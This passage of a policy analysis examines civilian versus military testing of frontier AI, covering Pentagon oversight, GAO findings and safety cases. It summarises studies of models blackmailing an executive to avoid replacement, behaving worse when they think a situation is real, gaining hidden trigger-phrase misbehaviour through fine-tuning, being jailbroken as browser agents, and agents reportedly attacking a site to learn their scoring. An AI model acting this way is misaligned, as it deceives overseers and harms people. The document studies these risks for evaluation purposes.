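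The 30-day target also creates a practical problem, because a test campaign that takes longer than a month cannot finish before the model is in use. Testers then have to work faster, test after fielding, or rely on results that the developer or a civilian institute produced before the release. The memorandum does not discuss civilian evaluation, but its timetable makes early results on the shared model more useful.

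The argument from responsibility can be used against a company as well as an institute, as the demand for "any lawful use" shows. In the department's view, a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. In October 2026 the company asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A civilian evaluator that only reported results would be asking for far less than Anthropic did, though officials may not see it that way.

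### Testing an ally's model

Sovereignty also limits testing across borders. The UK AI Security Institute already tests American models by agreement with the companies that make them, and it could go on testing a shared model that the Pentagon had adopted. But no state has authority over another's armed forces, so the institute could examine a deployed American military system only if the US government invited it.

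Britain and the United States share intelligence and fight together, so a summary written by an American system may end up informing a British decision. The British government therefore has reason to ask how the system performed in testing and where it is known to fail, and it can decline to rely on the output if it gets no reply. American test results would not be enough to show that a system is suitable for British use, because the two countries have accepted different treaties. Britain has banned cluster munitions, for example, and the United States has not, so a planning tool that is lawful for American forces could propose something unlawful for British ones.

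An ally that runs a foreign model in its own forces can bargain as a customer. It could ask for notice before each update, the right to test each version on its own network, permission to keep an older version running, and reports of failures elsewhere. Britain bargained this way over the F-35 fighter. In 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft without the technology needed to operate and maintain it independently, and the two governments reached an agreement that year. But Britain was the largest foreign partner in that programme, and a small country that buys a few thousand accounts has much less leverage. It can instead choose a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, which it can test without permission, though such models are usually less capable.

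### What the state's own testers do

The US military already has a large testing system. Each service has its own test organisations, which run the developmental and operational T&E described earlier. They are overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983 because it did not trust the services to report honestly on weapons they wanted to buy. The director approves test plans for major programmes and reports to both Congress and the Secretary, and a major weapon cannot enter full production until that report is in. The office is inside the department but independent of the services, and it is the best evidence that internal testing need not mean self-certification. However, it concentrates on large programmes and may never review a commercial model bought through a modest contract.

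Lawyers carry out a separate review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers ask, for example, whether users can aim the weapon at a military target or it strikes soldiers and civilians alike. To answer that for a machine-learning system, they need test data, and a later update to the system can make their answer out of date. It is unclear when software that only advises a commander counts as a means or method of warfare.

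DoD Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, adds further rules for autonomous weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the system must pass realistic testing against an adaptive enemy. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable parts of the defence authorisation act for 2026. The directive is the Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, but it does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not apply to the Army's planned hacking agents or to a language model that drafts options for a headquarters.

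Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI, applies more broadly, to AI across defence, including office software, so it would cover such an adviser. Each major defence organisation names a senior officer responsible for compliance. Project teams assess the ethical and legal risks over the system's life, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. The ministry writes these rules and also judges whether its own projects meet them.

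Congress has now ordered the Pentagon to build something closer to a frontier evaluator. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which the president signed in December 2025, creates a cross-functional team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the framework must cover testing procedures, performance standards and compliance with ethical principles, and the level of assessment must depend on the risk of the use. The department had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team, but it is unclear whether it met that deadline. It has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework and until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

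Under the section, a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department and be tied to an important information system. A targeting or intelligence tool with 60 expert users would therefore be exempt from the compulsory assessment, while a widely used personnel chatbot might not be. The operational test office is not among the assessment team's required members, though the Secretary may add it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads the team, and under the January strategy the same official must act as a "Wartime CDAO" and speed up delivery. However, the section also requires procedures for using assessments by other executive agencies, which would let the Pentagon adopt results from CAISI, the American civilian institute, without repeating the tests.

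The Barrier Removal Board can waive department policies, but it cannot waive the team or the operational test office, because both exist by statute.

The intelligence agencies have a parallel mandate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 6603 of the act covers publicly available models in classified environments and orders testing standards for common uses, including standards for performance, safety and lawfulness. The act also sets up a steering committee on the most advanced AI, which must send its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 (Harper, 2025). The House Armed Services Committee's list of contents for the following year's bill includes an AI incident reporting programme and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

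### How well it works

Testing rules need staff to apply them, and in May 2025 Hegseth cut the operational test office roughly in half, from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said that a review had found redundant functions, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order did not cover the services' own test organisations, which do most of the hands-on testing, but it weakened the office that checks their work just as the department was beginning to buy frontier models. Congress has since required that it receive a certification before the Secretary eliminates certain cyber red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

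The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has published the fullest outside review of the department's own oversight. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The programme is based on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, which cover matters such as governance, testing and staff training. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents.

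Six of the ten officials who answered had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment. Four reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts this more starkly, describing four cases in which no requirements matched the tenets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and the other seven said somebody would.

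Finding operational risks may mean a team is doing its job, so the four teams that found none could be the more worrying ones, unless their projects were harmless or had barely begun. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some were at an early stage. She also told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, so a project that ignores them breaks no binding rule. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are harder to explain away, because language models change with each update, and a team that doesn't know who will watch the output cannot promise that anyone will notice a fault.

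The findings on structure were better. Nine of the ten organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities.

The department's central work on responsible AI was in worse shape. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three, and officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The council through which the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four organisations reported problems in that period that joint work could have eased.

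GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the division's staffing needs, and the department agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had made neither change by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the report was published. Before the report came out, three Democratic senators wrote on 21 September that they were concerned agencies were putting AI adoption ahead of "effective governance", Military Times reports.

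GAO asked officials about guidance and procedure but did not examine whether any of the ten systems was accurate or safe. How well a project is documented does not show how well it works. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, probably fewer than the true number, and GAO warned against generalising from its ten cases to the rest. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy, although GAO updated its descriptions of the projects to March 2026. The report is therefore not evidence that civilian evaluators would find more faults than the military's own testers, but it does undermine the assumption that knowledge of the mission already reaches the people who need it, or that the department has enough staff to act on it.

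Bot Mutiny reports two complaints from the survey that bear on the choice between inside and outside testing. The Marine Corps said that the department's tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, where the department's testers have the clearest advantage over civilians. The Air Force said that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. A security clearance does not solve that problem. The Air Force would still have to get the information from the developer, or from somebody who had tested the shared model, even if its own people did all the testing of the finished system.

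## The case that frontier evaluations are the wrong tool for weapons and intelligence

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, think that testing a general-purpose model shows very little about whether an army can rely on it. People who want civilians to test military AI and people who want the armed forces to do it tend to agree that such tests do help. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West call capability evaluations and red-teaming "a weak substitute" for the methods engineers use to assess defence and other safety-critical systems.

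They also criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, for choosing capability evaluation. They want the Pentagon to keep to its older safety standards. Under one of these, MIL-STD-882, engineers should eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest.

### What a safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the work behind it, which runs roughly as follows:

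1. Define the system, its use and its surroundings.
2. List the hazards, meaning the potential sources of harm.
3. Estimate the risk from each hazard, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.
4. Decide how much risk is tolerable.
5. Remove hazards, or reduce the risk from them, until what remains is within the limit.
6. Set out the argument and evidence, have a named person accept the remaining risk, and revise the case for as long as the system is in use.

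Engineers often express the limit as a safety integrity level. A safety function may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and 0.001 to 0.01 per cent at the highest. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the thinking behind such limits to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr thought technologists should measure a risk and society, through its institutions, should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

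A frontier evaluator usually tests a general model without specifying a user, the hazards for that user or a tolerable failure rate. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. They see the same weakness in red-teaming, because whether an output is hazardous depends on what someone will do with it. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) make the narrower criticism that existing safety benchmarks do not test whether models follow the law of war or rules of engagement. They propose a better benchmark, but it would still not specify how the model will be used.

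### A worked example

Suppose an air force wants a model to read intercepted messages, drone reports and news, and write a one-page summary of each proposed target for the officers who choose what to strike. The model would be examined differently under the two methods.

| | Frontier evaluation | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | The shared model, with standard instructions | The model, its data, the analysts who check it and the officers who use it |
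| What the tester asks | How often does the model invent facts? Can planted text hijack it? Does it deceive its users? | How often does a summary that presents a civilian building as a military one reach the deciding officer? |
| Test material | Varied tasks, mostly from public sources | Cases that match the languages, sources and time pressure of the campaign |
| What counts as a fail | A score beyond a level that the evaluator or developer chose, or a clear case of deception | A rate of dangerous errors above the limit, or a hazard that nobody can show is under control |

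Suppose, for illustration, that the responsible authority will tolerate one dangerous error in 1,000 summaries. If the true rate of dangerous errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. The testers therefore need about 3,000 realistic cases without a dangerous error before they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is within the limit.

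If they find 12 errors in 3,000 cases, a frontier evaluator could report that the model was right 99.6 per cent of the time, which might be the best score of any model. The safety engineer would fail the system, because an error rate of 0.4 per cent is four times the limit.

The air force could then have an analyst check every summary against the original messages. If the analyst catches nine errors in ten, the rate falls to 0.04 per cent and the system is within the limit. If a hurried analyst catches only half, the rate is 0.2 per cent and the system fails again. The model is the same in both cases, so testing it alone could not show whether the system is within the limit.

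The limit must also account for how many targets the officers consider. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. A rate of one dangerous error per 1,000 targets would mean about one such error on the first day.

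A similar error seems to have nearly caused an international incident in the spring of 2026. American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN story with four anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes how the error spread. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot combined public and secret material and misidentified it. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely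 and called off the operation.

A frontier evaluation could have warned that the chatbot sometimes invents conclusions, but that was already known. A hazard analysis would have made someone identify what could keep an invented conclusion out of a formal report, which in this case was one analyst. That analysis would first have required defining how the chatbot would be used, which is hard to do for a general chatbot. By the standards Khlaaf and Myers West defend, that difficulty is a reason not to give the chatbot to intelligence analysts.

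### Can safety engineering do better?

A review of Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests how far frontier AI evaluation is from the standards of safety-critical industries. The safety case argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed it by those standards and found no definition of severe harm, no model of the system or its surroundings, and no published analysis of the hazards. DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model was bad at stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would be bad at stealth in deployment.

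The reviewers also doubted that an AI system needs exceptional stealth to do severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any concealment. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's view that ordinary unreliability deserves more attention. The reviewers still praised DeepMind's openness and thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

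Safety engineers may not be able to produce the failure rate they ask for. Feakins and colleagues, who want frontier developers to learn from safety engineering, expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly on models this complex and unpredictable. In the example above, the 3,000 cases have to resemble the next war, and the testers may have to start again when the developer updates the model. Khlaaf and Myers West do not show how to overcome these problems. They can consistently reply that a system nobody can show to be safe should stay out of targeting, but that is mainly an argument against deployment, and it would count against military testers as much as civilian ones.

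### What a civilian pass might be taken to mean

Suppose a civilian institute tests a model on invented crises and publishes a report with nothing alarming in it. The official responsible for approving the targeting summariser reads that a respected institute has tested the model, and signs off. Khlaaf and Myers West worry about such approvals because they think terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" suggest compliance with military standards, so officials may approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety".

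An official who relied on a frontier evaluation would be treating a result for the shared model as if it covered the deployed system. The official would still not know whether the use was lawful or wise, because even a summariser that made no mistakes could be used in a bombing campaign that ought not to happen.

The mechanism is plausible, but Khlaaf and Myers West don't name any official whom a civilian result has misled in this way. Safety engineers call the same problem "paper safety", where a document only serves to rubber-stamp a decision. An institute can reduce the danger by stating which uses it did not test and by refusing to certify anything, as the British one does, but it cannot control how a minister quotes its report.

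### Keeping commercial models out

Khlaaf and Myers West had already proposed a more drastic remedy in *Mind the Gap* (2024), written with Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal. They argued that insulating military AI from commercial models "may be necessary". They were writing about intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, the work of finding and watching what an army may later attack.

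They also fear that an adversary could use the personal data in commercial models to find and target people. Developers train these models on huge collections of text and images that include information about private people. Attackers can extract some of this information by questioning the model, and no known method reliably prevents it.

The rest of the case concerns the army's own security. An enemy can practise on a commercial model until it finds an attack that also works on the military version, or plant false material on websites where developers collect training data. Military engineers normally guard against tampering through traceability, a record of every component and everyone who worked on it. Developers of commercial models cannot supply such a record for all their data or for everyone who graded the models' answers during training.

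Separation would help more with the second problem than with the first. An adversary could keep using commercial models whatever the Pentagon did, so the authors also want developers to remove personal data from training. They concede that a model built only for the military would still be inaccurate and could leak its training data. It would probably also be less capable if its builders could not train it on most of the web.

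If armies adopted separate models, civilians would no longer have a shared model to test, and level 2 evaluation would lose most of its relevance to military use. At present, armies are moving toward shared models instead. Hindustan Times reports that a former senior US official told CNN the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

### Better weapons and lost trust

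Evaluators who work on military tasks may also end up improving weapons. If an institute finds that an AI summariser confuses two villages with similar names, and the air force fixes the error, fewer civilians may die by mistake, but the air force can also strike faster and with more confidence. Supporters of military AI see this as a benefit of testing. War on the Rocks warns that operators learn to distrust and bypass a model when nobody has worked out where it fails. Good testing would remove that reason for avoiding the model.

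Some of an institute's staff may have joined to prevent catastrophes and would not want to assess military or intelligence applications. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting platform, and Google let the contract lapse. A small evaluation body could find it harder than Google to replace staff who left.

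Foreign companies and governments may also hesitate to share unreleased models with an institute that helps its own country's air force. An article in Tech Policy Press makes a related complaint about AI companies, arguing that the focus on limiting the US military's surveillance of Americans "should unsettle the rest of the world". People abroad could be similarly unsettled by an evaluator that worked closely with one country's forces.

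These worries rest on analogy, since the Google protest and the Tech Policy Press article both concern companies that sell or supply AI rather than evaluate it. They also apply more to private work for a military than to published tests. An institute that privately helps an air force correct its targeting system is contributing to a weapon. If it instead publishes a test of commercial models on a fictional crisis, the air force, its critics and foreign governments all get the same information, although the air force may still be best placed to use it.

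### What frontier evaluators could still contribute

Safety engineers can test only for hazards that somebody has thought of. An air force listing the hazards of a document summariser would include wrong coordinates, but might not include the model investigating how its testers are scoring it. In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West described claims about what models might do on their own as speculative. That description became harder to maintain in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently in a similar attempt to find out how they were being scored.

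The safety engineer's statistics also depend on frontier evaluation. Three thousand test cases without an error are evidence of a low error rate in use only if the model behaves the same way in use as in the test. A model that recognises tests, or deliberately underperforms in them, breaks that assumption, and frontier evaluators are the people who study whether models do this. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of proof on this point as a weakness of DeepMind's case, so frontier evaluators have not solved the problem either.

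The two methods can be combined by using frontier results as evidence about particular hazards. In the example, the enemy might plant a false message for the summariser to read, and a frontier evaluator's test of how easily planted text hijacks the model is directly relevant to that hazard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety-engineering method to the claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Even Khlaaf and Myers West accept that bringing systematic safety thinking to capability evaluations can be constructive.

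Civilian evaluators can also use the law to define failure. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested off-the-shelf models in simulated conflicts and counted how often they chose civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. Every model did so, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Such a result is useful even if no army has agreed on a tolerable failure rate, though a simulation without human staff cannot give the error rate of a real headquarters.

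Finally, an evaluator's refusal to take part is unlikely to stop deployment. After its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026, according to War on the Rocks. If a supplier could not stop the Pentagon, an institute that supplies nothing has little chance of doing so. People who object to lending an institute's name to such systems can still favor abstaining, since their objection doesn't depend on stopping deployment. But an institute that abstains also gives up the chance to report that a system failed.

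## Do civilian test results hold for the military versions of the same models?

A civilian institute's tests of a commercial model apply to an army's system only to the extent that the two behave alike. That depends on how much they have in common and whether their differences affect the behaviour being tested. A fair amount is now public about what American forces have bought, but much less is public about how their versions behave, so most of the evidence on their behaviour comes from experiments on commercial and open models.

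### How much the two markets share

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform for unclassified work, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. By then 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel had used the platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

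These products seem close to the commercial originals. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the announcement of ChatGPT Mil promised "a familiar commercial experience". Familiar features don't prove that the underlying model is the same, but the speed of adoption is another clue. A Pentagon official said that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. That leaves little time to retrain a model, unless Google prepared the government version in advance.

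Less public information is available about classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The announcement doesn't name any models or describe any tests. Some of the eight companies are better known for chips or cloud computing than for their own models, so the list doesn't show which models are in use.

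Anthropic supplied models for the Pentagon's classified work before these companies did. The Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's models after the dispute described below, and in September Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Maven, the targeting platform, had moved months earlier. Michael added that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. The military therefore kept its targeting platform but changed the model inside it. Test results for Maven with Claude would be of little use in assessing Maven with Grok. An institute that had tested all three commercial models, however, would have had relevant findings both before and after the change.

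The same article describes the Pentagon's new models as "military-tuned" and "government-tuned", but doesn't explain what the tuning involved. It could mean further training on military documents, or just different instructions and settings. According to Hindustan Times, the former official who told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies described them as "wearing lipstick", which suggests that the changes are superficial. That is one anonymous person's view of the tools analysts use, and it may not apply to every classified system. But the difference between commercial and government tools is evidently small. CNN's report left it unclear which kind of chatbot was behind the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

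China's armed forces also draw on commercial work, according to the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report to Congress. The report, quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*, says the People's Liberation Army gets support from companies and universities through "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology between the civilian and military sectors. It lists coding for cyber operations, answering questions for military decision-makers and tailoring propaganda as possible uses of language models. It says these arrangements give the army an "opportunity" to adopt private breakthroughs, but that statement doesn't show that a particular company's model runs in a particular system. Where Chinese companies publish their models' weights, a foreign institute can test the originals but can't see what the army has changed.

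### One model, eight layers

If an army adopts a commercial model as a planning adviser on a secret network, its version may differ in eight ways from the one the developer sells to banks and hospitals. Civilian test results may still hold despite some of these differences but not others.

| Layer | What may differ in the army's version | Civilian findings likely to survive | What needs retesting |
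|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing, or the army may run an older release | Capabilities and tendencies of that exact release | The main findings, whenever a new release replaces the old one |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on military documents | Most capabilities | Refusals, honesty and conduct outside the trained task |
| Refusal settings | Fewer refusals, and weaker or absent filters | What the model can do without safeguards | Refusals of lawful orders, and ways to catch misuse |
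| Instructions | A military role, with rules on the use of force | Tendencies that appeared under many different instructions | Conduct under the real instructions, especially where they conflict |
| Tools | Planning software and intelligence databases | Skill with similar tools, and weakness to planted text | Mistakes and overreach with the real tools |
| Data | Secret reports, some of them an enemy's deception | A tendency to invent facts, as a warning | Error rates on the real material |
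| Permissions | More or less power to act without approval | What agents attempt when they have the chance | What the agent can reach, and who can stop it |
| Users | Trained analysts, or a duty officer at 4 a.m. | Very little | How often users notice a mistake |

The best public account of a real case is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from the lawsuit over Anthropic. It describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The technical facts come largely from Anthropic's own declarations, but the government did not dispute them.

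Once a Claude model is deployed, its weights don't change by themselves, and Anthropic can't alter them. To update the model, the company has to train a new one and supply it as a replacement. Test results for one version therefore apply until another replaces it, whereas results for a system that kept learning in the field might gradually become outdated. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work and comparing the answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

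Refusals and filters differ much more. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic doesn't see the scores. If a civilian team found that the commercial filters stopped nine out of ten requests for help with a cyberattack, that figure would be almost useless for predicting how Claude Gov would handle the same requests. If the team had tested the commercial model with its filters switched off, as government institutes often do, the result would be much closer to what a military user gets.

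An evaluator can't tell from a product's name how much it can do on its own, and permissions are hard to establish even on the unclassified platform. The War Department said in May that users of GenAI.mil had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months, but in September an official with access told Vincent, "I can't build agents." The department and the official may have meant different things by "agent", or access may vary among staff.

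### What fine-tuning can change

Of these layers, fine-tuning is the most likely to invalidate a civilian result without anyone noticing, because the model still does its ordinary work well. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke down GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*).

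An army could get a milder version of this effect even if it trained a model only on harmless data. The same team fine-tuned a small Meta model, Llama 2, on an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers. They gave it 330 harmful requests before and after the training, and had another model grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. This shows that a customer can weaken a safeguard by accident, but the models are old and the training was crude, so the figures are weak evidence of what a developer's own engineers would do to a current model.

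A military customer may want a model that refuses less, but fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that no customer would want. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without disclosing them to the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some in favour of AI ruling over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

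Two variations on the experiment matter for armed forces. In one, the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, and the fine-tuned model did not become hostile. The code's apparent purpose seems to have made the difference. A cyber unit that trains a model to write attacks might avoid trouble in the same way by making the lawful purpose clear in its examples, but this is an untested guess. In the other variation, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have passed the model.

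A standard refusal test could also have missed the problem, since the model trained on flawed code still refused most openly harmful requests. On a wider set of questions, less than 20 per cent of its answers were bad, and the effect was weaker in the open models the team tried. Fine-tuning on intelligence reports is also very different from fine-tuning on sabotaged code. A clean civilian result for the original model therefore can't rule out hostility once somebody has trained the model further, though the experiment does not show that military versions are hostile.

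### The same weights in a different setting

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

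The researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. But if belief accounts for even half of it, unclassified proxy tests, the kind used at level 2, could overstate how well the deployed system would behave, because a model may recognise an invented border crisis as a test more easily than it would a headquarters' real message traffic. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't end it, so an army could not rely on instructions alone to prevent it.

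Tools can have a similar effect. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, gave models control of a web browser and 100 harmful tasks. After people reworded the requests to get around refusals, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks. More broadly, the models often attempted tasks in the browser that they refused in a chat window. A civilian chat test would therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with access to a planning system, but a civilian test of agents would be a better one.

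### What developers publish about government versions

Developers could narrow this gap by testing both versions and publishing how the results differ. Most already publish a system card, a document reporting the tests they ran, with a major commercial model. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had undergone the same safety testing as its other models and refused less often when working with classified material. The announcement gave no results for either claim. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or the supplier of Grok has published a system card for its government version.

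Instead, the public mostly gets assurances. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* quotes OpenAI's head of government sales, who promised "clear safeguards" and "meaningful human judgment". *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil also went through months of security testing. Security testing usually checks whether a service protects its data and accounts, so even thorough testing can leave open whether the model's advice is good.

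A developer may have sound reasons not to publish how a classified version behaves. Those reasons are weaker for an unclassified planning and paperwork tool such as ChatGPT Mil, where publishing a short list of changes and the results of a few repeated tests would reveal little.

### Developers' terms as a substitute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that a developer's terms of use may not substitute for an evaluation by keeping customers from using a model for tasks it is unfit for. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions technically or see how the department used the model.

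The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March 2026, after the company refused to drop its two remaining limits and accept "any lawful use". A California district court ruled in August that this was illegal. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a broader statute (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it.

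Anthropic's limits rested partly on its view of what its models could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. An independent evaluator could examine that claim. In the contract negotiation, however, the question became who had the authority to set limits, and the Pentagon resolved it by going to other suppliers. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many of them had never raised such concerns. Switching suppliers removed the restriction but did not show whether ChatGPT or Grok is more reliable than Claude in the uses Anthropic had prohibited.

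The litigation also includes a test result applied to the wrong version. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the CDC was using the general commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court nonetheless relied on refusals at "one agency", apparently the same incident, when it found the Pentagon's fear of refusals during operations reasonable. Refusals were among the behaviors Anthropic had deliberately changed for its government customers.

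The appeals court had better technical grounds for the majority's holding that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the Pentagon's operations, which Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But a tendency that training puts into a model's weights is still there when the weights are moved to a classified network. This applies to every developer's model, and it is the main technical reason to test the model that the civilian and military versions share.

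### How much a result on the shared model is worth

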